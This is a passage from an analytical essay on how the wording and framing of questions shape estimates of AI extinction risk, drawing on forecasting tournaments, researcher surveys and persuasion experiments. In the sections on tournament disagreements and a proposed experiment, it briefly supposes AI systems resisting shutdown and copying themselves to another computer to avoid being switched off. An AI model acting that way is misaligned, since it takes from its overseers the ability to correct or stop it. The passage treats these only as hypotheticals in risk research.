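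Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains some of the gap between the superforecasters' and experts' estimates, but most of it concerns what would happen once such AI existed. The organisers of the 2022 tournament later asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could replace human labour entirely. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. (The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because not everyone answered.) The assumption therefore reduced the experts' estimate from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times.

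Field found two clusters of opinion among the experts. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The groups disagreed about how important AI safety is, but 78 percent of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

This division fits the arguments in the tournament, where participants disagreed about whether people would keep AI away from critical systems and whether AI might resist being switched off. It also resembles a pattern in the O'Donovan survey. Researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a human can) was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5 percent versus 1 percent) and much less likely to name hype (2 percent versus 10 percent).

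Lack of control is one of the main components of dread risk, so the experts who worry most about AI describe it much as members of the public describe a nuclear reactor they dread. That resemblance alone doesn't make the experts' concern heuristic. Whether engineers can reliably stop or correct an AI system is partly a factual question, and an expert may have reached either answer from test results. Calling AI a tool can also be a shortcut. A researcher who has easily switched off thousands of programs may assume the next one will be just as easy to stop, without checking whether it has properties that would make it harder.

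## How the wording of a question changes the number

An estimate such as the AI experts' 3 percent for extinction is useful only if it depends on what they think about AI and not on how the researchers asked. Researchers can check this by asking again in different words that mean the same thing. In the earlier example, two people living below a dam both put the chance that it will fail at 1 percent. If a researcher later asks them to complete the phrase "1 in X", the one who read the inspection reports should write 100, because the reports haven't changed. The one who has always hated the sight of the wall has nothing to calculate from, and might write 20 or a million.

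Someone who fails this test has an unstable estimate. Failing doesn't show that the true risk is higher or lower, because neither answer came from knowledge of the dam. It also doesn't show that fear produced the first answer, since a person with no feelings about the dam could be just as inconsistent. Passing is weak evidence too, because anyone who has read "1 percent" in a newspaper can convert it to 1 in 100 without knowing where the figure came from.

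Some effect of format is normal. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "a 5% chance" less risky than "1 in 20 people", although the two are equal. If the same holds when people produce numbers, someone who wants to express mild unease will choose a smaller probability when answering in the form "1 in X people" than when answering with a percentage.

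### From 2 percent to 1 in 30 million

The best-known example involving AI comes from a public survey that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament, the XPT, whose report the Forecasting Research Institute released in July 2023. The survey's 912 respondents were college graduates, and Williams notes that most lived in Britain or the United States. They first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers showed the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked for each risk as "1 in X".

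| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A 2 percent chance of extinction is 600,000 times as large as a chance of 1 in 30 million. With a world population of 8 billion, the first corresponds to 160 million expected deaths and the second to about 270. A government would treat AI as an emergency if it used the first number to set its budget, and would hardly think about AI if it used the second.

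Normally, only evidence should move a person's estimate that far. Going from 1 in 30 million to 2 percent would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 610,000. That is equivalent to about 19 independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable if AI will cause extinction as if it won't.

From the percentages alone, the public would have seemed to hold much the same opinion as the specialists, since its 2 percent lies between the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent. The public's median for AI was a similar share of its median for all causes in both formats, 40 percent in the first and 50 percent in the second. Group medians don't show what any one person thought, but people may have had a steadier view of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any of them is.

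### Three explanations for the drop

The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which of the two caused the drop.

Percentages may have made the first answers too high. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, in weather forecasts and election polls, so a respondent who thinks extinction very unlikely may write 1 or 2 without considering 0.0001. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives an example in the podcast *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the chance that AI would cause extinction, she said she was an optimist. Pressed on whether she meant zero, she said perhaps 15 percent.

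*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a related problem called the end-of-scale effect. Nobody can give an estimate below zero, so mistakes about very small probabilities mostly push the answers up. But this raises an average more than a median, and the public's 2 percent was a median. The respondents could also write small percentages, since their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.001 percent.

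The examples may instead have made the second answers too low. Someone who has just read about lightning and a newborn's chance of becoming president may assume that the researchers expect an answer like 1 in several million. Karger's team later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. But examples can also make an estimate more accurate. During the podcast, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000, so the example helped her, though one case doesn't show that examples usually help.

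Many respondents may also have had no number in mind. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to calculate a probability. Insurers can calculate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there is no record of similar species that built AI. A respondent might believe only that extinction is "possible but very unlikely", and answer 2 percent on one form and 1 in 30 million on another. The people who chose the lowest number on the list may have meant the same thing. On this view, both medians depend mainly on the form respondents were given.

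Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two as "1 in X", and one group of each kind would see the examples of rare events first. If the percentage format accounts for the difference, the "1 in X" answers should be far lower even without examples. If the examples account for it, people who read that the chance of death by lightning is 0.0003 percent should give tiny percentages too. If people have no number in mind, their answers should rise or fall with every new list of examples.

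No published study appears to have done this for AI risk, or to have tried the "1 in X" version on experts or superforecasters. Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet done so but might. In November 2025, a staff member wrote that LEAP, the institute's regular expert survey, includes tests of wording and that the results would follow. The institute has also begun testing wording on questions with known answers. Early results from an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov, with a few hundred people, suggested that some ways of asking about rare events produce more accurate estimates than others.

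Experts would probably change their answers less than the public did, because many of them had thought about the question before. Superforecasters are used to small probabilities. Their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001 percent, or 1 in a million, so the percentage format did not prevent them from giving very low estimates. The tournament's background material on AI may have influenced participants, since it listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5 percent. But the superforecasters had the same list and settled on 0.38 percent, so it can't have determined everyone's answer.

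The effect on experts would matter even if it were a thousand times weaker than the effect on the public. It would still divide an estimate by 600, which would turn 3 percent into 1 in 20,000.

### Wording effects among AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of wording on specialists, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The team ran it in October 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's most capable public model. They randomly gave each participant one of three questions about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

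| Cause named in the question | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the third question should not have a higher answer than the first. The medians make the inconsistency look larger than it was. When many people answer exactly 5 or 10 percent, a small shift in opinion can double the median. Here the share answering at least 10 percent differed by only four points, which chance could explain in samples of 1,321 and 661 people. If the difference is real, naming a specific cause may have made extinction easier to imagine, as the availability heuristic would predict.

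All participants also divided 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. Only 38 percent gave at least 10 points to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". That category includes extinction, and participants had to assume that such AI would exist, so the share should have been at least as high as in the other questions. Some people may have counted disempowerment as merely bad, or filling in four other boxes may have reminded them of better outcomes.

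These differences are tiny compared with the one in the public survey, but Grace and colleagues also changed the wording much less. They asked for a percentage in every question about extinction and never included a list of rare events. If asking for a percentage raises everyone's answers, it would have raised them on all of these questions. The results therefore can't be used to rule out the concern of critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some of them AI researchers, that the survey's framing had biased it towards alarm.

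Wording had a larger effect on dates. Half the participants estimated how likely a milestone was by a given year, and the other half estimated the year by which it would reach a given probability. Both questions concern the same curve of probability against time, but for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the first group put the 50 percent point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. Some later studies have split their respondents in this way as a precaution, including *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which asked whether AI will have experiences.

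The largest gap was between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Participants gave machines a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so a machine that can do all of a surgeon's tasks should be able to do a surgeon's job. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. Before the question about all occupations, participants had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further off. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Participants may also have thought that an occupation involves more than its tasks. The wording affects how urgent the risk seems, because a person who expects such machines in 2116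 has less cause to worry about this century.

The survey can still show how opinion changes. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. The team asked in the same way both times, so the wording cannot explain the shift to earlier dates. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, lists another wave in 2024 with results "coming soon", but they do not appear to have been published.

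### When a share of votes is not a probability

Researchers can also change the meaning of a number when they report it. In its first round of questions, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 28 percent for slow progress and 23 percent for rapid progress. The institute first reported the 23 percent as the average expert's estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

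But the experts had predicted a share of votes. An expert's expected share for "rapid" depends on three things:

expected share = (chance of rapid progress × share choosing "rapid" if it happens) + (chance of no rapid progress × share choosing "rapid" anyway)

Suppose one expert puts the chance of rapid progress at 25 percent. She thinks 92 percent of the panel would recognise it, and that nobody would choose "rapid" otherwise, so she expects 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" on average (0.25 × 0.92). Another expert puts the chance at 10 percent. He thinks 80 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" if he would choose it himself, and 17 percent would if he wouldn't, so he also expects an average of about 23 percent (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.17). They give the same answer, although the first expert thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as the second does.

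Readers pointed out the problem in November 2025, and by 2 December the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The LEAP panel later estimated the chance of a catastrophe separately for slow and rapid progress. Weighting those estimates by 28 and 23 percent to get a single estimate of AI risk would again treat the expected votes as probabilities.

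Disagreement about the scenario descriptions makes the votes even harder to interpret. One critic complained that the slow scenario was far too ambitious to be the lowest option, since it had AI completing about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. A member of the LEAP team replied that other people thought AI had already reached that level.

Asking people to predict each other's answers, as the 2022 tournament did, can still improve forecasts. Karger describes an experiment with 1,500 members of the public in which those who tried to predict superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and more accurate than those with no incentive. But they were predicting forecasts of an event, whereas the LEAP experts were predicting votes. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes a later LEAP question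 that avoids this error. Respondents give the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists.

### Checking answers against each other

A single person's estimates can also contradict each other. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call judgments coherent if they obey the rules of probability and logic, and correspondent if they match the facts. We can check an estimate of extinction by 2100 for coherence now, although we can't yet check it against the facts.

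| Check | Estimates that cannot all be right | Relevant data on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| A longer period can't have a lower risk | 3% by 2050, 2% by 2100 | XPT forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 |
| Separate causes can't add up to more than the total | 4% from AI and 3% from nuclear war, but 5% from all causes | XPT forecasts for AI, other causes and the total |
| A specific event can't be more likely than a general one that includes it | 10% for extinction through loss of control of AI, 5% for extinction through AI of any kind | The differently worded questions in Grace and colleagues' survey |

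The superforecasters' medians pass the first check. Their estimate of AI-caused extinction rose from 0.0001 percent by 2030 to 0.03 percent by 2050 and 0.38 percent by 2100. But medians can hide individual mistakes. One participant in the tournament recalled that some people gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

Asking about a longer period can also show what a forecaster has to explain. In the institute's later discussion between people who disagreed about AI, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1 percent. But they put the chance of a wider set of disasters within 1,000 years, including the loss of half the population, at 30 percent. If that risk were spread evenly over the 1,000 years, the chance of such a disaster before 2100 would be about 2.7 percent (1 − 0.7^(77/1000)). The sceptics can reasonably answer that the second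 question covers more outcomes and that the danger will come later. But the late arrival of powerful AI can't be their reason for expecting later danger, because they gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically important fields.

Researchers have to apply the second check to individuals, because medians may not add up even when each person's estimates do. Suppose three people estimate the risks from AI and from everything else as 4 and 0 percent, 0 and 4 percent, and 4 and 4 percent. Each person's estimates are coherent, with totals of 4, 4 and 8 percent, but the median is 4 percent for AI, for everything else and for the total. The check is harder to apply to the Delphi study's 18 catastrophic risks, which overlapped and came without a total.

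People who fail the third check make the same mistake as the travellers who offered to pay more for insurance against terrorism than for insurance against all causes. Grace and colleagues gave each version of their extinction question to different people, so their results can suggest this mistake only in the group as a whole. No published study appears to report how many AI experts pass all three checks.

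Such a study would be worth doing because coherence is some evidence of accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues note in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that giving more weight to people whose estimates obey the rules of probability can make a group's combined estimate more accurate. But coherent estimates can be wrong by any amount. The public's medians of 2 percent for AI and 5 percent for all causes are consistent with each other, and so are 1 in 30 million and 1 in 15 million. Only a comparison between the two formats shows that something is wrong.

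## Experiments that separate feeling from evidence

Checking a person's answers against each other can show that an estimate is unstable, but not whether feeling or evidence produced it. To find out, researchers have to change one and keep the other the same. The best model for this comes from research on nuclear power.

### What the name of a technology adds

In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) asked 1,226 Americans to choose a mix of electricity sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. Everyone saw figures for the risks of each source. These included the number of deaths in each source's worst past accident, according to Dove (2019) in *Public dread of nuclear power limits its deployment*. Half the participants also saw the names of the sources, such as solar, natural gas and nuclear, while the others chose from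 the figures alone.

Nuclear power's share of the mix was 6.6 percentage points smaller among people who saw the names. Abdulla and colleagues estimate that dread leads people to choose 40 percent less nuclear generation for 2050 than they otherwise would. If both numbers measure the same difference, nuclear power's share was about 16.5 percent without the names and 9.9 percent with them.

Both groups had the same accident figures, so those figures can't explain the difference. Dread could explain it, but the name also reminds people of radioactive waste and of the cost of reactors, which Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes as a bigger obstacle to new American plants than public fear. Some participants may have stopped trusting the figures once they knew the figures were about nuclear power. The shares also had to add up to 100 percent, so people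 who like solar power would have chosen more of it when they could recognise it, leaving less room for nuclear power even if they didn't dread it.

The 6.6-point gap therefore measures everything the name adds, and dread may be only part of it. Researchers could separate out the effects of waste and cost by telling both groups about them as well. The larger the remaining gap, the stronger the case for dread would be.

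### Why the design is hard to copy for AI

Livingston's comparison of the terms "artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" included no risk figures. To run an AI version of the nuclear experiment, researchers would have to give all participants the same description of a system and the same risk figures, but tell only half of them that the system was AI.

Researchers could already run this kind of experiment for some narrow uses of AI. They could ask patients to choose between ways of reading a medical scan, describing each by how many tumours it misses and how many false alarms it raises. If fewer patients chose the AI system when they were told it was AI, the difference would measure the effect of that label.

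There is no accident record for a global catastrophe, so researchers would have to use someone's estimate, such as the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction this century or the AI experts' 3 percent. If participants read the lower number and rejected AI only when they saw its name, they might dread AI, or they might have heard that other specialists think the danger is greater. Hiding the name would also be difficult, since most people could guess that a new technology that might escape human control is AI.

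In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers, on average, see a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Estimates varied widely, and more than half of those who didn't use AI at work put the chance below 5 percent. The researchers found no statistically significant rise in layoffs or fall in job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI.

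They conclude that workers' fears have not come true, but past layoffs can't refute a forecast about the next two years. Workers' other forecasts give more reason for doubt. In 2024, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 percent, close to the actual rate of 16 percent. Over two years, 13 percent a year comes to about 24 percent, so for the AI forecast to be right, AI alone would have to cause nearly as many job losses as workers had recently expected from all causes.

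The fear was greater among workers more familiar with AI, though the psychometric research might suggest the opposite. Workers who used AI in their jobs put the chance at 25 percent, compared with 18 percent for those who did not. Among people in similar occupations, every ten extra hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher. Hartley and colleagues think that workers who watch AI do a central part of their job, such as programming, learn that it could replace them. Alternatively, workers in the most replaceable jobs may use AI more.

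An experiment could test whether calling a technology "AI" adds to workers' fear of losing their jobs. All the workers would see the same chart of layoffs after companies in their field adopted a new technology. Half would read that the technology was AI and half that it was office software, and everyone would then estimate their own chance of losing their job.

### Headlines about catastrophe and forecasts of job losses

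The largest experiments on the fear of AI used news headlines. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI causing a catastrophe, about harms it already causes, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

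Participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the 0.31-point rise was not significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

Participants in the third experiment rated existential risks as less likely than present harms, even after reading about catastrophe. If dread alone determined concern, the most catastrophic outcome should have caused the most concern. Dread of AI in general should also have spread from one harm to another, but it spread only a little, if at all. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by 0.12 in the third, where the rise was not significant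 after correction.

Hoes and Gilardi were mainly testing critics' claim that warnings of extinction distract people from the damage AI is already doing. They found no consistent evidence of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result, but the third experiment did not replicate it.

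When asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, people rated existential risks about the same as present harms. This fits the numbing that Slovic and others describe, since someone who had thought about the number of deaths would surely rate extinction higher. However, the scale stopped at 10, so anyone who gave job losses a high rating had little room to put extinction above them.

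These experiments can't show whether the headlines worked by frightening people or by informing them. A reader who learned from a headline that some scientists take extinction seriously could reasonably raise their estimate of the risk, even if the headline also frightened them.

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang instead varied only the forecast date. In March 2024 they told three groups of Americans that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that, among the 2,440 participants, earlier dates generally did not cause more concern about job losses than later ones. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

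This result seems odd whether people go by feeling or by evidence, because a danger two years away should be both more frightening and more urgent than one 36 years away. Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible. In early 2024 the best public chatbots still needed close supervision on long tasks, so a worker could reasonably have ignored a forecast that they would replace whole professions by 2026. Researchers therefore need to ask whether people who don't respond to a piece of evidence believed it.

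### Changing the words and removing the facts

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether wording can change people's views when the content stays the same. They took published articles about chatbots' underlying models, or about systems that recommend films and products, and wrote two versions of each. They wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

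The analysis included 815 people in the United States, who answered questions about AI before and after reading. The questions covered losing control of AI, its effect on jobs, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. Human-like wording made little or no difference to almost all the answers.

Ninety-seven of the participants read a different packet of excerpts about AI disasters. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety tests. Although the packet was about severe dangers, the results didn't show clearly whether it made them more worried about losing control of AI.

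Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its language. That fits the results for human-like wording, but the disaster packet differed from the others in both substance and tone. It compared AI with nuclear weapons and warned that the clock was ticking. Researchers would need a calmly written version of the same packet to find out whether its arguments or its alarming tone changed people's minds.

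Another approach is to keep the persuasion and remove the evidence. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed conspiracy theories discussed them with an AI system. The system was much less persuasive when researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Cutting its side of the conversation from about 1,226 words to 588 did not detectably weaken its effect, and neither did warning people that it would try to persuade them.

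Researchers could adapt the work on conspiracy theories to AI risk by having one chatbot cite safety test results and limiting another to urging people to worry. A third could cite reassuring results, to test whether calm people also respond to evidence. The findings might differ from those on conspiracy theories, because many well-established facts contradict a false conspiracy theory, while specialists still dispute much of the evidence about AI catastrophe. People who respond to facts may also still reach wrong conclusions, since they may respond just as strongly to claims that a chatbot has invented.

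### The audience at a talk about extinction

Asking people the same question twice can change their answers even when they learn nothing relevant in between. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power. They then read one of eleven arguments for the danger and answered again. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and the rest gave the same answer.

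One of the eleven arguments was a dummy: that AI might contribute substantially to music production, which is no reason to expect extinction. Yet participants rated it the third most compelling, and two of the real arguments did worse than it at raising estimates. Without the dummy, an experimenter might have credited the real arguments with changes that would have happened anyway.

The argument that experts take the danger seriously was the least effective. This may have been a sensible response, since the example of an expert estimate in the argument was 5 percent, while participants' own estimates averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11. For many of them, the experts' opinion was reassuring. The most effective arguments described ordinary human activities getting out of control. They did better than arguments about hostile or superior new agents, which should have been the most alarming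 if dread explained the responses.

The same problem of interpretation affects a study of an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

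*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Participants chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

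| Knowledge of the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who respond to evidence should show this pattern, because those who already know the arguments have taken them into account. But newcomers might also be easier to impress with a striking story. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write stories with an AI system about how a policy problem might affect their own lives. In one experiment the problem was a long wait for a doctor after cuts to science funding, and in another it was a cyberattack on satellites.

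The stories made both risks feel closer than an expert-written story on the same subject did. They also increased support for action, strongly for satellites but only weakly for science funding. In both experiments, the estimated effects were larger among people who knew less about the subject, even though the events in the stories were imaginary. The pattern at Harvard therefore doesn't show whether the newcomers were responding to Soares's evidence or to the force of his presentation.

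Kestin and Soares also found that audience members became more confident in their estimates, and they consider this a sign of genuine updating. But a persuasive speaker could have the same effect without giving any evidence. Suppose a woman in the audience raised her probability that AI is dangerous from 50 to 70 percent, which treats the evening as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. That is reasonable if she was about 2.3 times as likely to hear such things if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. A test result that Soares cited might meet that standard, but his skill as a speaker would not, because he could be just as eloquent if he were wrong.

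The study had no control group that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments, from answering twice, or from wanting to agree with the speaker. The anonymous poll would have reduced the social pressure but not removed it. Participants also reported their prior knowledge only after the event, so those who had changed their minds may have concluded that they had known very little.

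The audience also did not resemble the public. Its median estimate was in the 40–60 percent range before Soares spoke, while the AI researchers who answered a similar question for Grace and colleagues gave a median of 5 percent. The people at Harvard had chosen to attend an evening event about a book that predicts everyone will die, and only about half of the roughly 180 who came completed both surveys. The group of self-described experts was so small that two people lowering their estimates brought down its average.

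### Crossing vividness with the strength of the evidence

None of these experiments changed both how frightening a description was and how strong the evidence was. Sunstein's earlier study of arsenic in drinking water came close. It varied the probability of cancer and gave some students a gruesome description of the disease. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) reports results from a second group, at Harvard Law School in 2008. The table gives the average amount students would pay to remove the risk.

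| Chance of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |

When the risk was ten times as large, students who had read the plain description would pay about four times as much, while those who had read the gruesome one would pay only 18 percent more. Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that students learned little new from the gruesome description, since many deaths from cancer are painful. The result is suggestive, but some groups had fewer than 20 students.

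A similar experiment on AI would randomly assign people to four groups. Everyone would read about a system that might escape its developers' control and cause a disaster. Two groups would read only that many people could die, while the other two would read a description of a hospital ward during a blackout the system had caused. Within each pair, one group would get weak evidence, such as a single laboratory reporting that a system resisted being switched off in one of 1,000 tests. The other would get strong evidence, such as five independent laboratories reporting this resistance in one out of 20 tests. Participants would then estimate the chance of such a disaster by 2050.

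Suppose the median answers are 2 percent for plain and weak, 8 percent for plain and strong, 6 percent for vivid and weak, and 9 percent for vivid and strong. These numbers are invented.

The next step is to convert each answer to log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On this scale, evidence of a given strength moves any starting probability by the same amount. For 2 percent, the log odds are ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89. The table shows the log odds in brackets, with each effect found by subtraction.

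| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence | Effect of stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 2% (−3.89) | 8% (−2.44) | +1.45 |
| Vivid description | 6% (−2.75) | 9% (−2.31) | +0.44 |
| Effect of vividness | +1.14 | +0.13 | −1.01 |

The stronger evidence produced a rise of 1.45 among people who read the plain description, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 4.3, and a rise of 0.44 among those who read the vivid one, a ratio of about 1.5. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, −1.01. People responded much less to the evidence when the description was vivid, which is the sign of probability neglect.

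If vividness had raised everyone's answers without making them less responsive to the evidence, the answers of people who read the vivid description would also have risen by 1.45, from −2.75 to −1.30, or about 21 percent. That would fit an affect heuristic in which fear raises the estimate but people still take account of the evidence. Their answer of 9 percent was the highest of the four but far below 21 percent.

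Researchers need to test both levels of evidence, because either one alone would mislead them about how much vivid descriptions matter. The descriptions triple people's estimates, from 2 to 6 percent, when the evidence is weak, but raise them only from 8 to 9 percent when it is strong.

Participants should also say how worried they are. If the vivid groups' estimates rose normally with the evidence but their worry stayed the same, that would also be probability neglect.

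Researchers could test low concern in the same way. Some participants would read a dry list of AI's benefits, and others a moving story about a child whose illness an AI system had diagnosed. Both groups would then get weak or strong evidence of danger. If readers of the story responded less to the strong evidence than readers of the list did, their good feelings about AI would be making them worry too little.

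The experiment would need far more people than Sunstein and Zeckhauser had. If individual answers in each group had a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, detecting an interaction of 1.01 four times out of five would take about 120 people per group, or nearly 500 in all. An interaction half as large would take four times as many. The researchers would also have to decide in advance how to treat answers of "zero", which has no log odds, or ask for the chance as "1 in X".

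### Objections to the design

A smaller response to evidence can be reasonable, because vivid details may carry information that overlaps with the evidence that follows. Suppose the vivid text described the system copying itself to another computer when engineers tried to switch it off. A reader who took this for a report of a real event would already have learned that systems can resist shutdown, so the five laboratories' results would add less. The interaction would then be negative even if every reader reasoned perfectly.

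To avoid this, the vivid details should describe what the disaster would be like for its victims, not how it would come about. Before the experiment, researchers could show both texts to another group and ask whether either gave a reason to think the disaster more likely. They could also use the same facts in both texts and change only the style, as Hou and colleagues did.

The numbers alone also don't show which group responded correctly. The plain readers treated the strong evidence as supporting the danger 4.3 times as strongly as the weak evidence. If the correct ratio was 1.5, they overreacted and the vivid readers were right. Researchers could ask specialists to rate the evidence beforehand, but specialists disagree about what laboratory tests reveal. A more reliable approach is to run the same experiment first on a hazard with known statistics, such as a type of industrial accident,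 for which researchers can calculate the correct response.

Some participants may also think that no disaster of this kind could be more than 10 percent likely. Those who started at 6 percent would then have little room to move, whatever had raised them to 6. A third group of each kind, given even stronger evidence, would help to check this. If readers of the vivid version then answered 30 percent, they had no fixed limit and had needed more evidence to move.

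Even a plain text can't remove the feelings people bring with them. Someone who has watched many films about killer machines may imagine one while reading a dry summary of test results. The experiment measures the effect of adding a little fear to whatever readers already felt, so it could find almost no effect of vividness even among people whose concern has depended on feeling for years.

Effects in a survey may also fade. Kestin and Soares questioned their audience on the same evening, Hou and colleagues measured only immediate changes, and Menon and Zhang's survey could not follow people over time. Researchers could test for fading by questioning all four groups again a month later. If the vivid and weak group fell from 6 percent back towards 2, the fear would have worn off. If the plain and strong group also fell, from 8 percent to 2, they would probably have forgotten the evidence,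 and their new calm would be no better justified than the other group's fear.

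## Forecasting records and reactions to new events

In an experiment, researchers choose the evidence and usually measure people's responses the same day. Old forecasts allow a check over a longer period, because events have since shown which were right. If the most accurate forecasters also agreed about the long-term danger of AI, other people would have a good reason to share their level of concern.

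### Whether accurate forecasters agree about the danger

The XPT was a 2022 forecasting tournament for experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of its 172 questions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

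Participants' accuracy scores on the settled questions had correlations close to zero with their estimates of long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. Readers therefore can't use the scores to decide whether to believe the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction caused by AI or the AI experts' estimate of 3 percent.

A real link could be too weak for this test to detect. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and concern would appear as about 0.1. A sample of 169 people is too small to distinguish that from chance.

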